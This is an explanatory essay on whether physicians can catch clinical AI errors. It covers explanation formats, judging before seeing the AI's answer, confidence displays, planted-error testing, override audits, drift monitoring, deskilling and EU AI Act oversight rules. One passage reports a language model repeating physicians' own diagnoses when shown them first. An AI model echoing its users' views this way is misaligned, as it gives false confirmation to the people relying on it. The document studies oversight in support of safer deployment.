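| Format of the advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong |
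|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have made radiologists less likely to override the AI's right diagnoses, but they followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as when they saw only the answer. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94 percent) than when it was correct (91 percent), which is hard to explain if they were checking the steps.

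Part of the gain came from better advice. The model's diagnosis was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 percent when it gave only an answer, and 65 percent when it gave a list and the first item was counted. An analysis that adjusted for these differences still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from it on cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. GPT-4 alone outperformed all the groups of radiologists.

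The ranked list is the clearest example of a format that can mislead, since radiologists followed its first diagnosis most of the time even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and so discourages the reader from considering others. Designers could easily miss this risk, because physicians learn to make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one idea too soon. The radiologists rated all three formats as about equally helpful, so a hospital cannot rely on staff preferences to choose between them.

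### Explanations that are cheap to check

To reconcile these results, Sánchez proposes that AI advice helps when the clinician can easily check it against the evidence. During a colonoscopy, for example, software can draw a box around a possible polyp, and the endoscopist only has to look at that spot. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, such software raised the share of patients in whom endoscopists found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. A diagnosis of a complicated illness is much harder to check, because the physician has to redo most of the reasoning. In a trial where 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, although the model alone scored 92 percent.

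Some heart ultrasound software measures how well the heart pumps and draws the outline of the chamber it measured, so a cardiologist can see whether the outline follows the heart wall. But some newer models infer that a valve is severely narrowed directly from the video, with no outline or blood-flow trace. Heo, Lee and Chang (2026) point out in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* that clinicians then cannot verify the result by eye.

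Comparisons with past cases, like those in Rudin's bird networks, could also make checking easier. A model that reads EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, could show a patient's trace next to the labelled traces it rates most similar. A neurologist could then judge whether the traces match, which is easier than judging a list of numerical weights.

We can estimate how quick a check has to be to be worthwhile. Suppose a hospital is willing to spend 100 minutes of physicians' time to prevent one wrong diagnosis, and that a check exposes 60 percent of the model's errors. With a 95 percent accurate model, each check prevents 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 errors on average, so it is worth up to three minutes. With a 99 percent accurate model, a check is worth only 36 seconds. More accurate models therefore need explanations that are faster to check, or busy physicians will reasonably stop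 checking them.

Nobody has tested Sánchez's hypothesis directly, and the aneurysm study suggests that it holds only when the reader has the skill to make the check. Inexperienced readers in that study accepted many false marks on arteries, even though a mark takes little time to check. A quick check also cannot help when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

Another option is to hide whether an answer came from an AI or a person. Heo and colleagues describe a trial of 3,495 heart ultrasounds in which cardiologists reviewed initial assessments of pumping function without knowing whether an AI or a sonographer had made them. They substantially changed 16.8 percent of the AI's assessments and 27.2 percent of the sonographers'. Because the cardiologists could not tell the two apart, neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion can explain the difference.

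### Judging before the AI's answer appears

Cognitive forcing changes when the expert sees the AI's answer. If a physician sees the answer first, it can act as an anchor and lead the physician to look for findings that fit. A physician who has already recorded a diagnosis should be able to treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported early evidence in *To trust or to think* (2021) that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

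A more recent experiment with medically trained participants found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, recruited 48 people: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened first, recorded an answer and a confidence rating, and could revise both after seeing the AI's answer.

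The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in tests, but they had edited its answers so that it got worse over time. It was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, so they must have overturned at least 9 percent of its right answers. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than the initial judgments of people who answered before seeing the AI's answers.

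The AI was always wrong in the last block, so accuracy there equals the catch rate. It was 52 percent for those who judged first and 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The gap is uncertain because each group had only 24 people. The spread of the scores implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is weak evidence that judging first did harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

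After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

#### Why people gave up right answers

Among people who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer, first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so many people had the right answer and then gave it up. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. This is a sensible response to hearing that the AI is 96 percent accurate.

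To see why, let a be the AI's accuracy and h the physician's, and suppose that they make their errors independently. On a yes-or-no question, when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The odds that it is the AI are

a(1 − h) : (1 − a)h

When a physician who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96 percent of the time, the odds are 0.192 to 0.032, or six to one, in favour of the AI. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60 percent, the odds are 0.12 to 0.32, and the physician is right in almost three out of four disagreements. The physician cannot learn which situation applies by recording a judgement first.

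It does produce a useful record, though. For the same physician, who is right 80 percent of the time, disagreements would have risen from about 26 percent of cases in the first block to 80 percent in the last. Most participants did not notice the AI's decline, but software that stores first answers could easily count disagreements and warn the hospital when they become more common.

The experiment had several limits. Almost half the participants had no professional experience, and all of them judged heart sounds without seeing a patient or a medical record. The AI failed quickly and in the same order for everyone. The design also cannot separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong answers. Real failures may be harder to notice, but an experienced cardiologist with a patient in the room has more evidence to check the AI against.

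#### Revising towards good advice

Physicians who commit to an answer first also revise it when the advice is good. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort. They answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment, then saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent among those who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63 to 80 percent among those who saw a Black woman. Much of the improvement was on the question where only 12 percent had initially chosen to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department.

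This shows that recording a first answer does not stop physicians from changing it. No group saw the advice first, so the study does not show whether judging first is better. It also used a single case, and no group reconsidered its answers without advice. Together with the heart-sound experiment, the study suggests that physicians who judge first will move towards both good and bad advice.

Bihorac describes a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) that compared having the AI give its opinion first with having the physician do so. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with an AI. They scored 85 percent on average when the AI went first and 82 percent when they did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research on older diagnostic software, whose suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis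 but had little effect afterwards.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answers could depend on the physician's. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the AI received them before answering, but in only 3 percent when it answered first. A physician might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI may only be repeating the physician's ideas. So if a hospital asks physicians to judge first, the software should hide their judgement from the AI until it has answered.

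Judging first may also help physicians in the longer term, because it makes them practise. Bihorac reports a Chinese study in which some medical students used an AI that gave answers on request, and others used one that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew both tools, 24.6 percent of students who had started with the questions solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4 percent of those who could ask for answers and 9 percent of those who had worked without AI. The analysis covered 389 of the 496 students and used only one test case. The result supports using questions to teach, but practising physicians may not have time to answer them for every patient.

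### Confidence scores

The heart-sound experiment shows the danger of giving an expert a single figure for the AI's accuracy. A confidence score for each case can be more useful. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could help reduce automation bias.

Suppose a physician is right 80 percent of the time on every kind of case, and the AI's confidence scores separate easy cases from hard ones:

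| AI's confidence | Cases | AI's accuracy | Who is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 98% | The AI, in 92% of disagreements |
| Low | 20 | 70% | The physician, in 63% of disagreements |

The AI is right in 92.4 percent of the 100 cases. A physician who knows only this figure should always accept the AI's answer, and will then be right equally often. A physician who also sees the confidence scores can accept the AI's answer in the 80 cases with high confidence and use their own in the other 20, which raises accuracy to 94.4 percent. This overturns 63 percent of the AI's errors and only 3 percent of its right answers. The improvement comes from using the scores to decide when to override, since neither the physician nor the AI has become more accurate.

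DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a display that researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences designed to show physicians a language model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Physicians can use the baseline accuracy to judge how much to trust the model in general, and the confidence signal to judge when to make an exception.

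Such a display can make confident errors worse. If the model gives a wrong diagnosis with 98 percent confidence, a green light beside it will discourage the physician from checking. A broken system may also keep showing high confidence. The accuracy figure should therefore be dated and come from recent cases at the same hospital, so that physicians do not rely on a test result from before the system was installed.

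### Scores that leave experts unmoved

Experts do not always follow a model's score. Lee and colleagues tested this with 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally accurately and scored each applicant from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73 percent of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

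When the two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between models had little effect on the officers' decisions. But the margin of error allows an effect of up to about 1.1 points, and only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so showing the higher score could have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

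The officers probably relied less on the score than the radiologists did because they had essays, recommendation letters and school records to read, and used the score partly to decide which applications to read first. The score also did not recommend a decision. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the officers were wise to give the score so little weight. The experiment also did not test a display of uncertainty, because the officers saw only one score and did not know that another model disagreed.

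Other experts with their own sources of information have resisted wrong scores. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that child welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the score displayed was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. By contrast, Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. A designer should therefore put evidence the AI did not use where the expert will see it, for example by showing the caller's own account next to the risk score.

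### Highlighting facts instead of giving an answer

A system can also point the expert to the few facts that matter most in the case, without giving an answer. Guo and Spiess (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* that the expert can then combine these facts with other knowledge, and that the system cannot invent them because they come straight from the record. In the ALS case, the language model cited a muscle test that was missing from the file, which a highlighting system could not have done.

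Guo and Spiess tested the idea in a simulation with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated buyer saw some of a home's 43 characteristics, such as its size or number of bathrooms, and estimated its price and the remaining characteristics. The error was 1 when the buyer saw nothing:

| What the simulated buyer saw | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten characteristics for every home | 0.385 |
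| Ten characteristics chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 characteristics | 0.236 |
| As many as helped for each home (typically 25) | 0.132 |

Choosing the facts case by case cut the error by more than half compared with a fixed list. It also did better than showing everything, because some characteristics pushed the buyer's estimate in the wrong direction. For example, having many bathrooms might suggest a high price for a home that is cheap for other reasons.

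The simulation's conditions were more favourable than a hospital's would be, because the algorithm was given each home's actual value and selected facts that would lead the buyer towards it. An algorithm that highlights parts of a patient's record would not have the true diagnosis, so it would have to select facts that support its own prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the highlighted facts could be misleading together even if each one is true.

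Real experts may also read more or less into a selection than the simulated buyer, which took each fact at face value and inferred nothing from the algorithm's choice of facts. A physician who sees no mention of kidney function might assume that it is normal, when the algorithm only ranked it too low to show. The display should therefore explain how it selects facts and keep the full record one click away. It could also reserve a place for the strongest fact against the model's prediction, since a physician needs that fact most to catch an error.

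## Testing the expert and the model together, before and after launch

A hospital cannot learn from published experiments how often its own physicians will catch a particular model's errors, because the catch rate depends on both the physicians and the model. It also cannot assume that someone else has checked. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only 34 of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration by early December 2025 had a registered prospective trial, and only three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

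### Measuring the expert, the model and the pair

A test before launch should measure the accuracy of the physicians alone, the model alone, and the two together. One group of physicians is enough if they record a first judgement on each case, then see the model's output, then make a final decision. These records also show why a physician failed to catch the model's error. Some physicians will have had the right answer and given it up, which better information about the model's reliability might prevent. Others will have been wrong from the start and need more skill or evidence.

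This procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, so its results may not hold on a ward where physicians see the model's answer first. A hospital that plans to show the answer first should compare separate groups with and without the AI. The software can still run in the background for the group without AI and store its answers. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends running the model this way before any surgeon sees its output, so that the hospital can check it on its own patients.

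The hospital should decide what counts as success before it sees any results. Suppose physicians alone are right in 85 percent of cases, the model alone in 92 percent, and the two together in 90 percent. The pair is more accurate than the physicians alone but less accurate than the model. If the hospital could let the model decide alone, the pair should have to outperform the model. If a physician must make the decision anyway, the pair only needs to do at least as well as the unaided physician. A hospital that chooses between these criteria after seeing the results could call the same result a success or a failure. The hospital should also decide in advance what margin of error it will tolerate and set a separate limit for the worst mistakes, such as missed cancers.

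### How many cases a test needs

A model that is 96 percent accurate makes only 100 errors in 2,500 cases. Testers can save time by planting known errors among the model's outputs, as the researchers did in the mammography and language-model experiments. If physicians catch a share c of n planted errors, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

If experts catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 0.098, or about 10 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent. Halving the margin to five points takes 400 planted errors.

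The formula assumes that the 100 results are independent. If ten physicians judge ten errors each, and some are much better at this than others, the margin is wider. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one physician's results, the margin grows to about 13 or 14 points. It is better to recruit more physicians and give each fewer errors.

The false-override rate must be measured on far more cases than the catch rate. For a 96 percent accurate model and a catch rate of 50 percent, the break-even false-override rate is about 2.1 percent. To measure a rate of 2 percent to within half a point, the hospital needs about 3,000 correct outputs. This precision is worth the effort because correct outputs are so common that a one-point error in the false-override rate shifts the estimate of joint accuracy by almost a full point, while a ten-point error in the catch rate shifts it by only 0.4 points.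 A test with 100 planted errors and 100 correct outputs would leave the hospital unsure whether its physicians help.

Planted errors should also resemble the model's real ones, which the hospital can collect during the silent period. Invented errors may be so obvious that anyone would spot them. Physicians who find an error in every fifth test case will also become suspicious, and may catch a larger share of errors than they would on a ward where one output in 25 is wrong.

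Airports test screeners during ordinary shifts. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could similarly add old scans to a radiologist's normal list, each with a known diagnosis and a wrong AI answer. Using old scans is safer than showing false answers about current patients, because a missed error can't affect anyone's treatment.

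### How the effect changes with experience

Physicians who have used a system for three months may treat it quite differently from new users. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this in any way. They propose measuring four effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for physicians on the same day, 12 weeks into a trial:

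| Physicians' experience of the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Use it today for the first time | 88% |
| Have used it throughout | 84% |
| Used it until today, now without it | 77% |

The global effect compares physicians who always have the AI with physicians who never do, and here it is 84 − 80 = 4 points. It is the sum of the immediate effect on first use (88 − 80 = 8 points) and the habituation effect, the change that comes with experience (84 − 88 = −4 points). The skilling effect compares physicians who have just lost the AI with those who never had it, and here it is 77 − 80 = −3 points.

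If a trial reported only the 4-point gain, readers would not know that half of the initial benefit had been lost, or how it could likely be restored. The AI clearly can help these physicians, so the hospital should examine how their use of it has changed before paying for a better model.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by giving some physicians the AI throughout, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it on staggered dates. Many trials show the AI for a random selection of each physician's patients. This design is simpler, but physicians carry habits from one patient to the next. If they have grown dependent on the AI, they will do worse on the patients they see without it, and the AI will look more useful than it is.

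*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a test that alternated whole days with and without AI readings of ECGs. Any physician who worked on both kinds of day could have carried habits from one to the other. The patients also differed. Physicians admitted 59.5 percent of them on days without the AI and 52.2 percent on days with it, and the two groups had different levels of a blood marker for heart failure. Patients admitted on AI days stayed an average of 13 days, compared with 17 for those admitted on other days, but the groups differed too much to attribute the shorter stays to the AI.

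The staggered design splits the physicians into many small groups, which makes each estimate less precise, and it requires the model to stay unchanged for the whole trial. A department with ten physicians could not run it alone, but several hospitals that buy the same system could run it together.

### Why an override rate says little by itself

After launch, the easiest figure to collect is the share of outputs that experts override. Suppose a model that answers yes-or-no questions makes 400 errors in 10,000 cases, and physicians override 500 of its outputs. Their override rate is 5 percent in both rows of this table:

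| Overrides of wrong outputs | Overrides of right outputs | Errors in the final decisions | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | 200 missed + 300 new = 500 | 95% |
| 350 | 150 | 50 missed + 150 new = 200 | 98% |

The model alone is 96 percent accurate, so the physicians in the first row make the decisions worse and those in the second row halve the number of errors.

A blind review of a sample of overrides can tell these two groups apart. Reviewers see the case and the two conflicting answers, then decide which is right. They aren't told which answer came from the physician and which from the model, because they may side with a respected colleague or with a machine they believe to be 96 percent accurate. In the first row, 40 percent of overrides are right, and in the second, 70 percent. With 100 randomly chosen overrides, the margin of error is about ten points, which is small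 enough to distinguish the two.

Reviewers make mistakes too, which pulls the measured figure towards 50 percent. If they pick the right answer 90 percent of the time, a true figure of 70 percent will appear as 66 percent, and a true figure of 40 percent as 42 percent. Reviewers will be more accurate if they have information the physician lacked, such as a biopsy result or a later scan.

The hospital also has to sample outputs that physicians accepted, because it cannot find the errors physicians missed by reviewing only their overrides. About 2.1 percent of accepted outputs are wrong in the first row and 0.5 percent in the second, so a sample of 500 would contain about ten or eleven errors in the first case and two or three in the second.

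All of this depends on a log with enough detail to reconstruct the decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care. To measure reliance, the hospital should also record the physician's first judgement (if there was one), the time spent on the case, and whether the physician opened the AI's answer. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it "silent override" when clinicians learn to ignore a system they find unreliable. Because they never press a button to reject its advice, they would appear to agree with it in a log that records only rejections.

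### Outcomes that nobody observes

Reviewers can settle many disputes by waiting to see what happens to the patient, but the physician's decision often determines whether anyone learns who was right. If a radiologist adds a suspicious spot to the report, a biopsy will usually show whether it was cancer. If she dismisses a spot that the AI marked, there may be no biopsy, and the hospital will learn of a missed cancer only if it is found later.

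Dismissals look more accurate than they are when some of the missed cancers haven't been found yet. Suppose radiologists dismiss 200 of the AI's marks, 20 of which are cancers, and only five of those cancers are found within a year. Going by its records, the hospital would conclude that 97.5 percent of the dismissals were right, when the true figure is 90 percent.

The same gap affects the data developers use to test a model. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that a dataset restricted to patients who have every test result may leave out low-risk nodules. The patients most likely to be missing are those whom AI could spare an unnecessary biopsy, which is a main reason to use it on thyroid nodules.

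One remedy is to offer a follow-up scan to a random sample of patients whose marks the radiologists dismissed. This costs money and causes some worry, but a scan is much easier to justify than a biopsy. Another is to adapt the bail study's method, using radiologists who order more follow-up than their colleagues in place of lenient judges. This works only if the hospital assigns scans to radiologists more or less at random. Either method will take years to give an answer for diseases that develop slowly.

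### When overrides become training data

Each override records a case where an expert thought the model was wrong, and a hospital can retrain the model on the final decisions that result. This is promising only if the physicians and the model together are more accurate than the model alone. Suppose the hospital retrains the model on all 10,000 final decisions from the table. If the physicians in the first row made those decisions, 500 are wrong, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would be 95 percent accurate, one point worse than the model it replaced. If the physicians in the second row made them, the new model could reach 98 percent.

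The loss may be smaller in practice because a model can average out physicians' random mistakes. But it will learn the mistakes they make consistently, such as underrating chest pain in young women.

Agreement with final decisions is also a poor measure of the retrained model's accuracy. In both rows of the table, the model agrees with 95 percent of final decisions, although its true accuracy is 96 percent. If tired physicians then stop checking and accept everything, agreement rises to 100 percent. A hospital that used agreement to measure accuracy would think the model had improved when physicians had only stopped checking it.

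Outcomes can also be misleading if the AI's warnings changed them. A sepsis model retrained on patients who recovered because of its alarms may learn that such patients are at low risk, as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients. Some overrides are unrelated to the model's accuracy, such as when a patient declines the recommended treatment.

A hospital can avoid most of these problems by retraining only on cases where a blind review or an independent test has established the right answer, including a random sample of cases where the physician and the model agreed. It should set aside some of these cases only for testing.

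Each retrained model also needs a new test with the physicians who use it. They may have learned over several months that the old model fails on blurred images, and may keep distrusting the new one on such images after the developers have fixed the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating every update as a formal change, with validation criteria set in advance and a way to return to the earlier version.

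### Drift that no single expert can see

A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists possible causes, including new devices, different patients, changes in how staff code diagnoses, and faults in other systems that supply the data. Participants in the heart-sound experiment mostly missed a drastic decline, and real declines are often less drastic.

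An individual expert has little chance of noticing that a model has become less accurate. Suppose a radiologist judges 80 cases every four weeks, is right 85 percent of the time, and records each judgement before seeing the model's answer. The model's accuracy then falls from 96 to 92 percent, which doubles its errors. If the two make mistakes independently on a yes-or-no question, they will disagree on about 14 of the 80 cases before the fall and 16 or 17 after it, a difference too small to notice. Among 40 such radiologists, however, the total rises by about 90, from 570 to 660, and chance alone would rarely move it by more than about 45.

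Such a rise should prompt an investigation, since it could also mean that the cases have become harder or that the radiologists are making more mistakes. The blind review can then establish whether the model or the radiologists are wrong.

Hospital-wide totals can still hide a local failure. If one of ten equally busy scanners is replaced and the model's accuracy on it drops from 96 to 80 percent, overall accuracy falls only to 94.4 percent. The hospital should break the figures down by scanner, ward and type of patient. It can also watch for some warning signs without knowing the diagnoses, such as a sudden change in the share of cases the model flags or in the number of missing values. Rerunning the model on a fixed set of old cases will expose an unannounced software change, but not a change in the patients.

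Managers should also decide in advance how bad the figures can get before they restrict or withdraw the model. Otherwise they will be arguing about the threshold while the model is in use.

There is little established practice to copy. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found only one guideline, which gave limited advice on what to measure. A third of the sources were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, nobody systematically re-evaluates most of the clinical AI tools in use.

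Clinicians seem to have little formal role in what monitoring there is. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The title is stronger than the finding, because 12 studies are a small sample and a hospital may have a mechanism that its researchers did not report. But these hospitals took the trouble to publish, so others may well do less.

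### Whether experts lose their skill

Experts can catch a model's errors only if they could have judged the case without it. If routine use of AI weakens that ability, they will catch a smaller share of the errors even if the model and the display stay the same.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy with polyp-marking software. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it routinely. They measured how often the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that this rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures to 22.4 percent of 648 (95 percent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

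Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and guessed that overreliance on AI was partly to blame. The study did not test this explanation, and it had no control group, so a change in the season or in the mix of patients could also have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). However, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that the later procedures had features that would normally favour a higher detection rate.

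A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
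|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more with the AI. Their detection rate looked higher afterwards than before, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists, but not between patients. The trial therefore gave no evidence that this group had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the software. The experienced group showed no significant change at any stage.

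This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced endoscopists, who most closely match the Polish ones, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about five points. The AI had not improved their results, so perhaps they gave it little attention and had less chance to become dependent on it. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. This trial also lacked a group that never used AI, so neither study measured the skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it. Together, the two studies give reason to monitor the risk of skill loss, but its size remains unknown.

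Regular practice without the system is an obvious precaution, and it also lets the hospital measure unaided skill. Reliably detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent takes about 800 unassisted procedures before the hospital introduces the AI and another 800 afterwards. No endoscopist does that many in a few months, so the hospital would have to pool results across endoscopists.

If the AI helps endoscopists find more growths, as it did in the randomised trial with 685 patients, they may miss some when they practise on patients without it. Pedersen and colleagues note that studies in ordinary practice have cast doubt on that benefit. Where the benefit is clear, endoscopists can practise on recorded procedures with known findings instead. Radiologists can get some practice on every case by recording a first judgement before seeing the AI's output, though this takes extra time.

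### Rare errors and vigilance

Even experts who keep their skill may stop looking carefully when errors become rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search artificial images of packed bags for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did. This result from laboratory volunteers may not fully apply to radiologists, who look for disease as well as for the model's mistakes. Still, it suggests that a test with frequent errors will overstate the share of errors experts would catch when the model is nearly always right.

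Suppose a model is 99 percent accurate and physicians catch only 30 percent of its errors. They will do net harm if they also overturn more than about one in 330 of its right answers.

If a model is 99 percent accurate, mixing four old scans with deliberately wrong model answers into every 100 normal ones would raise the number of errors a radiologist sees from one to five. Immediate feedback would show what these errors look like. But radiologists who expect more errors may also overturn more right answers. Doubling the share of errors they catch from 30 to 60 percent would add 0.3 percentage points to joint accuracy, and a half-point rise in the share of right answers they overturn would more than cancel that gain. A hospital that plants errors to keep its staff alert therefore has to track both rates. The case for planting errors is strongest where a missed error is much more harmful than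 a needless override.

### When experts stop using the system

Some experts don't open the system at all. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a four-week study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, which uses several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments in an emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the AI. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet physicians' use of the system fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study.

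Physicians also used the system less as each shift went on. The odds that a physician would open it fell by 28 percent with each additional hour on duty (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 38 percent). If that rate held throughout the shift, a physician who opened it for 70 percent of patients at the start would open it for about 14 percent eight hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible within a shift, although physicians may also have been busier or had fewer new patients towards the end. Fatigue does not explain the decline from week to week, since physicians begin each week with a fresh shift. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which patients the system was useful for. They were much more likely to open it when a case involved a radiology consultation.

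The average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), the developers of a system of the same name at Rambam hospital in Haifa had said it cut waiting time for specialist consultations by 25 minutes and the time to admit a patient by an hour. The study's results give little support to gains of that size, though low use may have hidden some of the benefit. For example, if an AI saves 20 minutes whenever a physician opens it, and physicians open it for 30 percent of patients, the average saving is six minutes per patient.

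A test should report results for all patients whose physicians could have used the AI, as well as for those whose physicians did use it. The results for all patients show what the hospital gains in practice. The results for the smaller group can mislead, because physicians choose when to open the system and may do so for unusually difficult cases.

Low use does no harm if physicians skip the AI only on cases they would get right anyway. The hospital can check this by running the AI in the background when nobody opens it and sending a sample of the cases where its answer differs from the physician's decision to blind review. Physicians were right to skip the AI if it was usually wrong in those cases. If it was usually right, and most of the physicians' mistakes came late in the shift, the hospital could keep the AI optional in the morning and have it interrupt physicians in the last hours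 only when a disagreement could change the treatment.

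## Legal duties and responsibility for the outcome

From December 2027, European law will require many organisations that use AI for high-risk decisions to appoint people who can override it, but the law does not set a minimum share of the AI's errors that these people must catch. Rules on credit scores, health insurance and weapons similarly call for a person to be involved, but rarely for evidence that the person can spot the system's errors.

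### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems include safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery, and tools that score exams, sort job applications or assess credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column applies them to a lung nodule detector:

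| The overseer must be able to | For a nodule detector, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Knowing how often it misses three-millimetre nodules |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembering that an unmarked scan may still contain a nodule |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of cancer |
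| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Deleting a mark, or reporting a nodule the tool left out |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switching it off without holding up other patients' scans |

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. The duty to make outputs interpretable is also modest, because Article 14 refers to whatever interpretation tools are available. A provider can therefore sell an opaque model with post hoc explanations, and the article doesn't require those explanations to be faithful.

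Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) weighs simple checklists against experiments with real overseers, which cost far more. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm in minutes that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to find out whether radiologists would press it at the right time.

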